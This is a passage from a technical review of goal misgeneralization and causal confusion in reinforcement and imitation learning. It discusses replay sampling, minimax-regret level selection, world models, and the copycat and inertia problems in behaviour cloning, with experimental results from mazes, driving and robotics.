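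In the maze and Traffic-World, drawing the same transition too often also sometimes made Q-values for the states just before and after it grow without limit. In Q-learning, the target for one step depends on the estimate for the next, so an error in a heavily sampled transition can spread to neighbouring transitions that are rarely sampled. This happened with the error-based and Variance-data scores but not with Variance-greedy. Limiting the size of each update helped somewhat. Scoring whole episodes, for example by the highest-scoring transition in each, also had some success. It made training much more stable but required additional choices about how to combine the scores.

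Noise is a more general problem. If the cheese were worth 0 or 20 at random instead of always 10, the best possible estimate would still be wrong by 10 every time. Sampling by error would keep drawing these transitions even after the agent had nothing left to learn from them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave noisy rewards and transitions to future work.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues show the effect in agents that learn online. In one test, the agent estimated the average payout of each of five slot machines. All five had the same average, but some were much noisier than others. When the agent sampled by error, it concentrated on the noisiest machine and made less accurate estimates than when it sampled by how much it could still learn. In a grid with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, the agent that sampled by error also spent too much time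 on the random part.

Their alternative divides uncertainty into a part that more learning can reduce, E, and a part due to noise, A. The score is

½ ln(1 + E / A)

If two transitions both have an E of 1, but A is 0.01 for the first and 4 for the second, their scores are 2.31 and 0.11, so the agent draws the first, cleaner transition about 20 times as often. Across 57 Atari games, an agent using this score had a higher median result than agents that sampled uniformly or by error, including one that differed only in using an error-based score. These results come from three seeds, and the experiments did not include a planted cue.

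The method also addresses a weakness in using disagreement alone. Five networks trained on the same data can all learn the corner rule. If they give the same estimates, their variance is zero even in the episodes where they are all wrong. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore include the squared distance between the ensemble's average estimate and the target in E. At the junction, five identical networks with an estimate of 6.92 and a target of 9.04 would have a disagreement of 0 but a squared distance of about 4.5.

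The high scores for rare transitions in Traffic-World suggest that Gupta and colleagues' networks did not yet agree after one epoch. Such agreement is a real possibility in other tasks, though, because simplicity bias pulls all the networks towards the same cue.

Studies of online learning also give reason for caution about error-based sampling. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) reports that the gains from error-based sampling on Atari games carry over inconsistently to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, where it often does no better than uniform sampling. The paper attributes this to the sensitivity of error-based scores to outliers, because versions that correct for it do help. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that it is still unclear when uneven sampling consistently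 beats uniform sampling. All three experiments by Gupta and colleagues used a small set of discrete actions, so they did not test tasks with continuous actions.

### A larger test on driving records

The closest later experiment uses continuous actions and recordings of real traffic. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained CQL agents on more than 100,000 driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them in closed loop in a simulator on 1,000 other scenarios. Most of the training scenarios are uneventful, and emergency braking and difficult merges are rare.

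To score the data, he trained five small behavioural cloning models, each on a different 80% of the recordings. A moment got a high score if the models predicted very different accelerations and rates of turning. For comparison, other agents used scores based on how rare the human driver's action was, or on hand-written signs of danger such as sudden braking and vehicles on a collision course.

| Sampling | Collisions | Left the road | Ran a red light | Success |
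|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, CQL | 16.0% | 29.5% | 15.0% | 63.5% |
| Uniform, CQL with a cloning loss | 14.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 64.5% |
| By disagreement | 5.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 81.0% |
| By rarity of the action | 6.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% | 79.5% |
| By signs of danger | 8.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 74.5% |

The agents with weighted sampling appear to have used the additional cloning loss as well, so the fairer comparison is probably a fall in collisions from 14.0% to 5.5%, which is still a large improvement. The procedure was also simpler than the one in the maze, because the scores were fixed before training and never went out of date.

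The experiment doesn't show that the uniformly trained agents were causally confused, because nobody planted a cue or tested the agents with and without one. An agent may collide because it relies on the wrong feature or because it has had too little practice at braking hard, and sampling rare moments more often could help with both. The paper also gives conflicting settings, which makes the result harder to reproduce. The main text lists a million training steps and a CQL penalty of 5, while the appendix lists 510,000 steps and a penalty of 2.

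Sampling by the rarity of the action did almost as well as sampling by disagreement and needed no ensemble. It would probably help less in the maze, because steps up or to the left are common there and how informative they are depends on where the cheese is. Disagreement between networks can in principle detect an unusual combination of step and cheese position, even when each is common on its own.

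Scoring individual moments prevented more collisions than scoring whole scenarios. Scoring whole scenarios by disagreement led to a collision rate of 8.5%. In Traffic-World, Gupta and colleagues had found that training was more stable with whole episodes. The two findings are compatible because the first is about final driving performance and the second is about training stability, but they suggest that the best unit to sample depends on the task.

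### Skewed robot demonstrations

Policies cloned from robot datasets show a similar bias. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that weighting every recorded state and action equally biases the cloned policy towards the more frequent behaviour.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) with two objects placed symmetrically to the left and right of a container. They instructed the robot to pick up one of them. They kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and reduced the number for the other, so that the first had up to 20 times as many. As the imbalance grew, the robot more often started towards the common object when told to fetch the rare one. Hiding the relevant parts of the picture strengthened this tendency. When they swapped which object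 was common, the preferred direction swapped too, so the robot didn't simply favour one side.

This setup resembles the corner maze, with an instruction in place of the cheese. But the test reduced both the number of rare demonstrations and their share of the data, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

Rebalancing helped in a task described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), where a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each usually appeared with a particular background colour. The tests all used the white background that went with horizontal pulling. A method called Cupid found that demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of white contributed most to failures, and rebalancing the data accordingly led to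 a success rate of 84%. Another method, which compared failed and successful states, was confused by the same correlation as the policy and wrongly identified the stacked book, the feature the robot should attend to, as the cause of failure.

Resampling failed in an experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*. They trained a robot policy on ten tasks with between 46 and 5 demonstrations each, then increased the sampling of the rare tasks using

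p_j = n_j^q / Σ n_i^q

where n_j is the number of demonstrations for task *j*. With q = 1, this is ordinary sampling, and smaller values of q make the tasks more equal. The average success rate was 26.5% with ordinary sampling, 25.1% with q at 0.75 or 0.5, and 27.1% with q at 0.25. At that last setting, the rarest task's share of the draws rises from 3.2% to 7.9%.

Zhu and colleagues explain that resampling repeats existing demonstrations without adding variety. In the rare tasks, the policy was about four times as likely as one trained on balanced data to fail while approaching the object. It had seen too few positions to learn how to reach the object, which is a different fault from knowing how to reach a destination but choosing the wrong one.

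The rarest robot task and the varied-goal mazes each make up 3.2% of their datasets, which is 5 demonstrations for the robot and 200 episodes for the mouse. The 200 mazes, with the cheese in different places, are varied enough to teach a general rule once training gives them more weight. The 5 demonstrations of putting a wine bottle on a rack may have too little variety to do this, no matter how often the robot trains on them.

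## How large a share of varied episodes is enough

At most 3.2% of the offline maze episodes had the cheese away from the corner, and uniformly trained agents learned from them slowly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), examines how the outcome depends on this share. It proves two theorems and tests them on agents that learn online in small mazes.

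### Distinguishing levels and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level can't train an agent out of pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less than the maximum true reward. If the shortfall exceeds some amount C, the level is C-distinguishing.

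A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The main exceptions are mazes in which walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese. Every policy gets zero reward in these mazes, so the reward is the same whichever goal the agent pursues. About 7% of the researchers' mazes with randomly placed cheese were unsolvable.

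The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in use. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The shortfall is the policy's regret, which is the best possible return in the level minus the return the policy earns.

A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. If it walks to an empty corner and stays, its regret is the entire return it could have earned.

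### Why a corner-seeking policy can count as near-optimal

Training time is limited and training rarely finds the best policy, so the first theorem assumes only that training ends with a policy whose average return on the training levels is within ε of the best. Returns are scaled to between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, then in deployment at least one of the policies that training might find is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best true return.

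The proof takes a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. Its average losses are

in training: at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α, which is no more than ε

in use: more than (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC

The zeros come from the definition of a non-distinguishing level, and 1 is the largest possible loss on this scale.

With α = 0.032, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.032 on average in the training mazes, so it counts as near-optimal under any training method with a tolerance of 0.032 or more. If the cheese is then always away from the corner (β = 1), and missing it means losing more than half of the maximum return, the same policy loses more than half.

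This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it will happen. A policy that goes to the cheese is also near-optimal, and the theorem leaves out the biases of the network and the training algorithm, which determine which of the two policies training finds. A share above ε doesn't guarantee success either. If going to the corner loses half of the maximum return in an average distinguishing level, a share of 5% lowers the average training return by 0.025, which is within a tolerance of 0.032. Nobody knows ε in advance for a real network, so the theorem can't be used to calculate a safe share.

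The theorem also applies less directly to offline learning, because it uses the return the policy would earn by acting in the training levels, while the recordings contain only the expert's returns.

### Thresholds in three small mazes

To find out when the failure occurs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish is the proxy goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, reaching the dish ends the episode without a reward. Keys and Chests adapts the earlier game of that name, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones.

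The researchers tried values of α from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. The agents learned with PPO on new levels drawn from a fixed mixture, a standard method called domain randomization. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests. The researchers then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, the agents pursued the proxy until the share of varied episodes reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in the distinguishing levels they went to the empty corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

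| Task | Training | Share of varied levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Online | About 10% | Smallest share that worked |
| Keys and Chests | Online | About 10% | Smallest share that worked |
| Cheese on a Dish | Online | About 1% | Smallest share that worked |
| CoinRun | Online | 2% | Worked |
| Corner maze, uniform sampling | Offline | 3.2% | Worked only after long training |

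The CoinRun figure is only an upper limit, because Langosco and colleagues did not test any shares between 0 and 2%. The true threshold could be much lower.

A minimum number of varied levels wouldn't work as a rule either. In Cheese in the Corner, the settings imply that a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.6 million levels, if each of the 256 parallel games gets a new level at every update. When 1% of the levels had randomly placed cheese, the agents saw about 16,000 such levels, 80 times as many as in the offline maze, but still learned to go to the corner.

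### Why the thresholds differ

The share needed depends partly on how easy the cue is to pick up. The agents in these grid worlds receive a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese had one grid but the dish had six identical ones, which the researchers added to make the dish more prominent. When they gave the dish only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a small share of varied episodes. The extra copies made the agents much more likely to pursue the dish. The mazes and the reward were the same throughout, so the cue's prominence alone can change how many varied episodes an agent needs.

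In most tasks, nobody sets a cue's prominence so deliberately. In Brown and Young's mazes, a cross shape influenced an agent's later choices the most and the colour black the least. A designer would have to know such preferences beforehand to estimate a threshold.

Training time also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. With a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits both the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε, and the slow correction in the junction example. The smaller the share, the less the extra training helped. Even after 1,500 million steps, these agents were less robust than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods described below. This experiment used three random seeds.

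The studies also differ in the kind of variation they used. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the varied levels had the cheese only within a square region around the corner. Ordinary training did poorly in the full test for every region size, including the whole maze. Langosco and colleagues had seen steady improvement as their region grew, but they placed the cheese at random within the region in every training level, not just in a small share of them. A small change in every episode is therefore not interchangeable with a large change in a few.

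*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tests the effects of variety and quantity separately in a simpler problem, in which a program has to select the right features from synthetic data. Selection accuracy rose from 20% to 100% when a measure of the differences between training environments was raised from 0.1 to 0.6. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but with diminishing returns once the environments were diverse. Although the result comes from outside reinforcement learning, it is another reason not to expect the same percentage of varied episodes to be enough everywhere.

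For the same reasons, the 3.2% in the offline maze can't be ranked against the online thresholds. Its agents saw pixels and had only 200 varied episodes, and the recordings never showed them an empty corner. They also trained on each recording many times. Repeated training makes the correct goal easier to learn, while some of the other differences make it harder.

### Judging a policy by its worst levels

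The corner-seeking policy passes as near-optimal because the many mazes where it succeeds outweigh the few where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging it by the few. Their objective, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy π that minimises

max over all level distributions Λ of the average regret of π on Λ

In the mixture for the offline maze, the corner-seeking policy has an average regret of at most 0.032. Its worst-case regret is close to 1, because the worst distribution contains only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

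According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return in use. The agent can see the whole maze, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret 0. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one it meets in use. This guarantee doesn't depend on the training share α.

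Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution approximately solves the minimax problem.

In practice a program has to search for the worst levels, and it may not find them. If its choice is within δ of the worst possible, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. It can weaken further if the agent sees only part of the level, because there may then be no single policy that is optimal on every level. The guarantee also applies only to levels that the program can choose and in which the reward is correct.

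When the researchers instead trained on the levels where the agent's return was lowest, the program filled its collection with mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. These made up about 80% of the collection for most training mixtures. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received any reward. An unsolvable maze has a regret of 0, since no policy could do better, so a program that selects for high regret and measures it correctly would not favor these mazes.

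### How level selection multiplies rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that choose training levels by estimated regret. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a buffer of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. In about two of every three rounds, it draws new levels from the training mixture and estimates the agent's regret on each. In the other rounds, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their regret estimates.

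Suppose the agent has learned to go to the corner. Its regret is about 0 in mazes with the cheese in that corner and high in most others, so high-regret mazes accumulate in the buffer even if they are rare among the new levels. Active sampling uses a similar idea to choose among recorded transitions, but here the agent plays the chosen maze itself, so it can walk to an empty corner and find that it gets no reward.

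The replay method can only keep levels that the run has drawn. The experiment's settings imply that a run draws about 3 million new levels. If 1% of them have randomly placed cheese, that gives about 31,000 such levels, enough to fill the buffer several times. If 0.001% do, there are only about 31.

The other method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each round of training, it copies the levels just used, makes 12 random changes to each copy and estimates the agent's regret on the result. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but they couldn't move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make many variants of a rare maze but couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a rare one. It did worse when the researchers let the last edit put the cheese back in the corner with the same high probability as in the training mixture, so at least part of its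 advantage came from copying rare mazes.

Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level as one estimate. They also used the exact value, which a path-finding program can compute in these small mazes but which would not be available in most real tasks.

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate worked at a share of 1%, and some worked at smaller shares. Ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact answer was very robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Replay with the estimate from the agent's own returns was the least robust. A run in either cheese task took about 80 minutes instead of 40, because estimating regret requires playing extra levels.

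When the researchers moved the cheese square by square around a single maze, some of the agents trained on high-regret levels still did poorly at certain positions. An average over many test mazes can hide these failures.

ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the training mixture contained no varied episodes, provided its edits placed the cheese at random. The edits would then supply the missing variation. Somebody would have to write a program that can move the cheese, but they wouldn't need to know in advance that the corner is the misleading cue.

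### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when ACCEL estimated the best possible return from the agent's own results. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so its best result so far can be well below what is possible.

In an invented example, a good policy would open three chests in a level, but the agent usually opens one and has never opened more. The true regret is about 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the method discards the level from which the agent has most to learn. Finding a single piece of cheese by accident is much easier, which may be why the same estimate worked better in the other two tasks. ACCEL did even worse than replay here, and the researchers suggest that the biased estimates harmed it more because it is more flexible.

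*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in current regret estimates. One common estimate scores a level highly only if the agent has done well in it at least once, which is unlikely in the hardest levels. Another gives high scores to levels where the agent did better than it expected, but the agent is more likely to do worse than expected in a hard level.

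Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, uses the critic's value estimates. Part of it is a lower bound on regret, which holds if the level has no randomness and the critic's values are correct:

regret ≥ highest value reached along the path − value at the start

The value at a given step is the reward collected so far plus the critic's estimate of future reward, discounted to the start. If the agent reaches a promising state, a better policy could have continued well from there. The full score compares the highest value reached at any step with the actual outcome. In experiments that included mazes where a few levels require a key, the score worked better than the older estimates for finding hard levels.

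Mead and colleagues did not test goal misgeneralization. Their score could in principle detect an empty corner, because a critic that predicts cheese there will have overestimated the return by the end of the episode. But a critic can also overestimate the value of an unsolvable level, so they give a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved. This rule would also exclude a maze where a corner-seeking agent has never found the cheese.

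### Learned world models

Each of these methods chooses levels, lets the agent act in them, and relies on a correct reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens after each action, could replace a simulator. If a world model can learn this from recordings, an agent could practise inside it without new contact with the real environment.

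*Imagined Autocurricula* tests this with a million recorded transitions from 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games. One network generates the next picture from the previous four pictures and actions. A second network predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended. The agent trains only on imagined episodes, each starting from a recorded state. A form of prioritized level replay stores starting states and episode lengths, and repeats those with the highest scores.

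On new levels of the maze game, agents trained this way averaged a return of 5.41. The return was 4.62 with randomly chosen starting states and lengths, and 3.92 with a fixed length of 15 steps. The best offline method without a world model scored 4.32. Choosing what to imagine therefore raised the return more than switching to a world model alone did, at least in this game and with three seeds.

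These experiments didn't test a skewed goal location, so they don't show whether a world model can correct a preference for the usual corner.

If the same method used the offline maze's recordings, its imagined episodes would begin at recorded states, so only about 3% of the starting points would have a varied goal. Prioritization could repeat these more often, but its score counts only errors in which things went better than the agent expected. Finding a corner empty is worse than the agent expected, so the score would not count that error.

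The reward predictor is a more serious problem. Like reward models trained on preferences, it could learn from the recordings that reaching the corner earns the reward. More imagined practice would then strengthen the mistake. *Imagined Autocurricula* uses several reward predictions, which might disagree about an empty corner, but it trains the agent on their average.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that better predictions of what happens next could worsen goal misgeneralization in agents that plan with a learned model. If the learned reward is systematically biased, an agent that predicts better would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

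Unlike the corner maze's recordings, the data in *Imagined Autocurricula* include mediocre and random play as well as expert play. A mouse that wanders at random will sometimes reach a corner with no cheese in it, and even a few such visits would give the reward predictor evidence that the expert recordings lack. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that imagined experience is generally limited by the model's accuracy and by what its data cover, and that online interaction can extend that coverage.

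*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead researcher, uses new interaction for this purpose. It starts with a world model trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then trains a second agent to act in the real game and find situations that the model predicts badly. A penalty keeps this agent's behaviour close to that of a reference player, because with a weak penalty it mostly swung the camera around. Training on the failures the agent found improved the model's predictions more than the same amount of training on the reference player's episodes. Güzel and colleagues measured prediction errors rather than which goal an agent pursues, and their method is no longer purely offline. In the corner maze, the equivalent would be to send a mouse to some empty corners and record that it gets nothing.

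## Imitation learning: copying the previous action

The most studied cue in imitation learning is the expert's previous action. Unlike the corner in the maze, this cue occurs naturally, because an expert's actions change gradually. A driver who is braking now will almost certainly still be braking a tenth of a second later.

A cloned policy may receive the previous action as an input, or infer it from something like the brake light on the dashboard. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that two consecutive video frames are often enough, because the difference between them reveals what the car just did. They call the resulting failure the copycat problem. Designers can't simply withhold the earlier frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving.

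### A car that never starts

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, and a policy chooses between brake and throttle ten times a second. The policy has learned to repeat the last action. The light then turns green:

| Frame | Light | Human driver | Policy's prediction on the recording | Policy's action when it drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | Red | Brake | Brake | Brake |
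| 3 | Green | Throttle | Brake (wrong) | Brake |
| 4 | Green | Throttle | Throttle | Brake |
| 5 | Green | Throttle | Throttle | Brake |

When tested on the recording, the policy makes only one mistake, because by frame 4 the human has pressed the throttle and copying the last action is correct again. When the policy drives the car, it copies its own last action. It braked in frame 3, so it brakes in frame 4 and in every later frame, and the car never moves.

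Suppose the human in the recordings always waits 30 seconds at a light and then drives for 30 seconds to the next one. Each cycle has 600 frames and two changes of action, so copying the previous action is right in 598 frames, or 99.7%. A second policy uses the traffic light, as it should, but misreads it in 2% of the frames, so it is right only 98% of the time. Behavioural cloning will therefore favour the copying policy, even though that policy can't drive.

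While the car is standing still, the recordings give

P(brake | brake in the last frame) = 299 / 300, or about 99.7%

A policy that always takes the most probable action will brake forever. One that samples its actions from these probabilities will start moving after 30 seconds on average, but it is as likely to start in a red frame as in a green one.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) generalise this in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. Cloning favours copying when the share of frames that copying gets wrong is smaller than the error of the policy that would earn the most reward, as 0.3% is smaller than 2% in the example. This is more likely when the expert's behaviour is smoother and the pictures are harder to read. The paper acknowledges that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since a third policy might fit the recordings better than copying does and also drive well. One such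 policy would repeat the last action unless the light had just changed.

### Showing the policy its last action

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of this cue by adding it to tasks that didn't have it. They used MountainCar (a car has to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot hops forwards) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the policy received the previous action as an extra number. In the Atari games, the researchers printed a symbol for it on the picture, as Gupta and colleagues later did with Enduro. The comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original picture in the Atari games.

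Every policy reached a near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The comparison policies approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that received the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to earn as much reward or never did. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the comparison policies but earned less reward when they played.

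These tasks had an artificial cue, and Gupta and colleagues found that the printed action did harm in only a few of 20 Atari games. But de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment without an artificial cue. Two networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead view, and they were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity here measures how badly the model predicts held-out driving data, so lower is better.

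| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with the better perplexity drove about half as far as the other and collided nearly twice as often, so perplexity was a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Searching for the inputs that matter

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose first trains one network to act on any subset of its inputs. A mask *G* contains a 1 for each input that the policy may use and a 0 for each that it may not. The policy is

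π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X ⊙ G sets the forbidden inputs to zero. The network also receives the mask itself, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. During training, each example comes with a random mask. MountainCar has three inputs including the previous action, so this one network contains 2³ = 8 policies.

The second stage looks for the best mask. In the version that uses returns, the agent plays an episode with one mask and records the total reward. A linear regression over all the episodes so far then gives each input a score *w*, and the next mask includes input *i* with probability

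1 / (1 + e^(−w_i / τ))

where τ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. If episodes in which the policy sees its previous action tend to go badly, that input's score falls and later masks mostly leave it out. Scoring inputs one by one keeps the search manageable. A picture summarised in 30 numbers has more than a billion possible masks but only 30 scores.

In the other version, the agent visits some states, picks out those where the masks lead to the most different actions, and asks an expert what to do there. The best mask is the one whose policy most closely matches the expert's answers.

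When it used returns, the search found the correct inputs for MountainCar and Hopper and came close to the comparison policies' reward after tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes to come as close in Hopper. Expert queries closed only part of the gap in these two tasks and didn't help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. Searching with expert queries still took fewer labels than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states that the policy itself reaches. For similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

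The masks work only if each input stands for one thing. A single pixel doesn't, so the researchers first trained another network to compress each Atari picture into 30 or 50 numbers that were as independent as possible. The compression lowered the rewards somewhat even without the printed action. The search then removed the additional harm from the printed action in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced it in Enduro. To test how much the separation matters, the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation. Mixing lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

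They couldn't find the right inputs from the recordings alone. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.654 bits, so correlation doesn't distinguish it from the true causes. The usual next step is to check which inputs still carry information about the expert's action once the preceding state and action are known. For all three inputs, the shared information then dropped below 0.03 bits. The present state follows almost completely from the preceding one, so even the true causes look irrelevant by this test.

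The need for separate inputs was a serious limitation. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on six simulated robots in 2020, it could not run on two of them because they had too many inputs. On the other four, it never clearly outperformed ordinary cloning with history, even though it had 100 interactions with the environment.

### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the inertia problem, a failure in driving simulators in which a stopped car does not start again. The policy received a single camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next moment, because it is waiting at a light or in a queue. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had trouble restarting.

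The speed gives much the same information as the previous action, but unlike the brake light, it is also necessary. A driver must know her current speed to decide whether to speed up. Masking the speed, as was done with the dashboard, would therefore remove a necessary input.

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if it timed out after the car had stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds. The share of such failures rose with more training data. In most of their tests, including those with dense traffic, 10 hours of data gave the best results.

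To fix this, they trained the part of the network that processes the image to also predict the car's speed. The image features then have to capture what explains the speed, such as a clear road or a red light, and the policy depends less on the speed input. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

| Town and weather | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
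|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | None | 92% | 97% |
| As in training | Regular | 72% | 83% |
| As in training | Dense | 28% | 42% |
| New | None | 66% | 90% |
| New | Regular | 54% | 56% |
| New | Dense | 13% | 24% |

Even with the remedy, Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to start, and they don't regard it as a final solution. The success rate also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in the random seed. One of two otherwise identical models often timed out because it kept stopping, while the other stopped less and hit more vehicles.

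### Removing information about the last action

In a 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of copying. They trained small networks to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine, without any observations. If a clone is copying, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six simulated robots. The error in predicting the clone's actions was about a third of the error for the expert's on HalfCheetah, an eighth on Hopper and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, like the car at the light.

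Their remedy works from recordings alone. An encoder turns the last two observations into a summary, and a decoder chooses the action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action. Training minimises

(error in the next action) + λ × (information in the summary) − α × (adversary's error)

while the adversary separately learns to make its own error as small as possible. The minus sign rewards the encoder for leaving out whatever would help the adversary. The middle term, an information bottleneck, adds noise to the summary and penalises any detail that isn't worth its cost.

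Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information useful for predicting the next one, because the two are usually the same. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the expert's next action. If the driver brakes in two consecutive frames, the adversary can already predict the first action from the second, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. When the driver switches from brake to throttle, the earlier action is harder to predict. A summary that revealed it would help the adversary, so the encoder learns to leave it out.

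The robots' observations contained joint positions but not speeds, so a single observation was not enough. Average rewards were as follows:

| Robot | Single observation | Two observations | Two observations with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
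| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

History helped ordinary cloning in five of the six tasks, but most of them still had a lot of room for improvement. Comparing a policy with and without history can therefore miss the copycat problem. For Humanoid, even the improved policy was far from the expert, which suggests that copying was not the main difficulty in that task.

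The test score was also misleading on Hopper. The version with the adversary but no bottleneck had more than ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned a higher reward, 683 compared with 293 for ordinary cloning.

All of this used joint positions. With camera images, Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant.

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

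For images, Wen and colleagues turned to a simpler method in 2021. They train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, so it can only copy. Its error is small in most frames and large where the expert reacts to something, such as a light turning green. They then train the actual policy on all frames, giving more weight to those where the copying network's error was largest.

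In the example of the car at the light, giving a weight of 10 to the two frames where the action changes raises the copying policy's weighted error from 0.3% to 3.2% (20 / 618). The policy that misreads 2% of the frames now has the lower error, if its mistakes are spread evenly. This weighting is similar to the active sampling that Gupta and colleagues used, except that the weights come from a known cue and stay fixed during training.

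Wen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA's densest traffic. The policies with history received the current frame and the six before it. The second column of results is for policies that didn't receive the car's speed.

| Method | Success with speed input | Success without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| History | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
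| History, DAgger with 120,000 expert labels | 35.2% | 28.3% |
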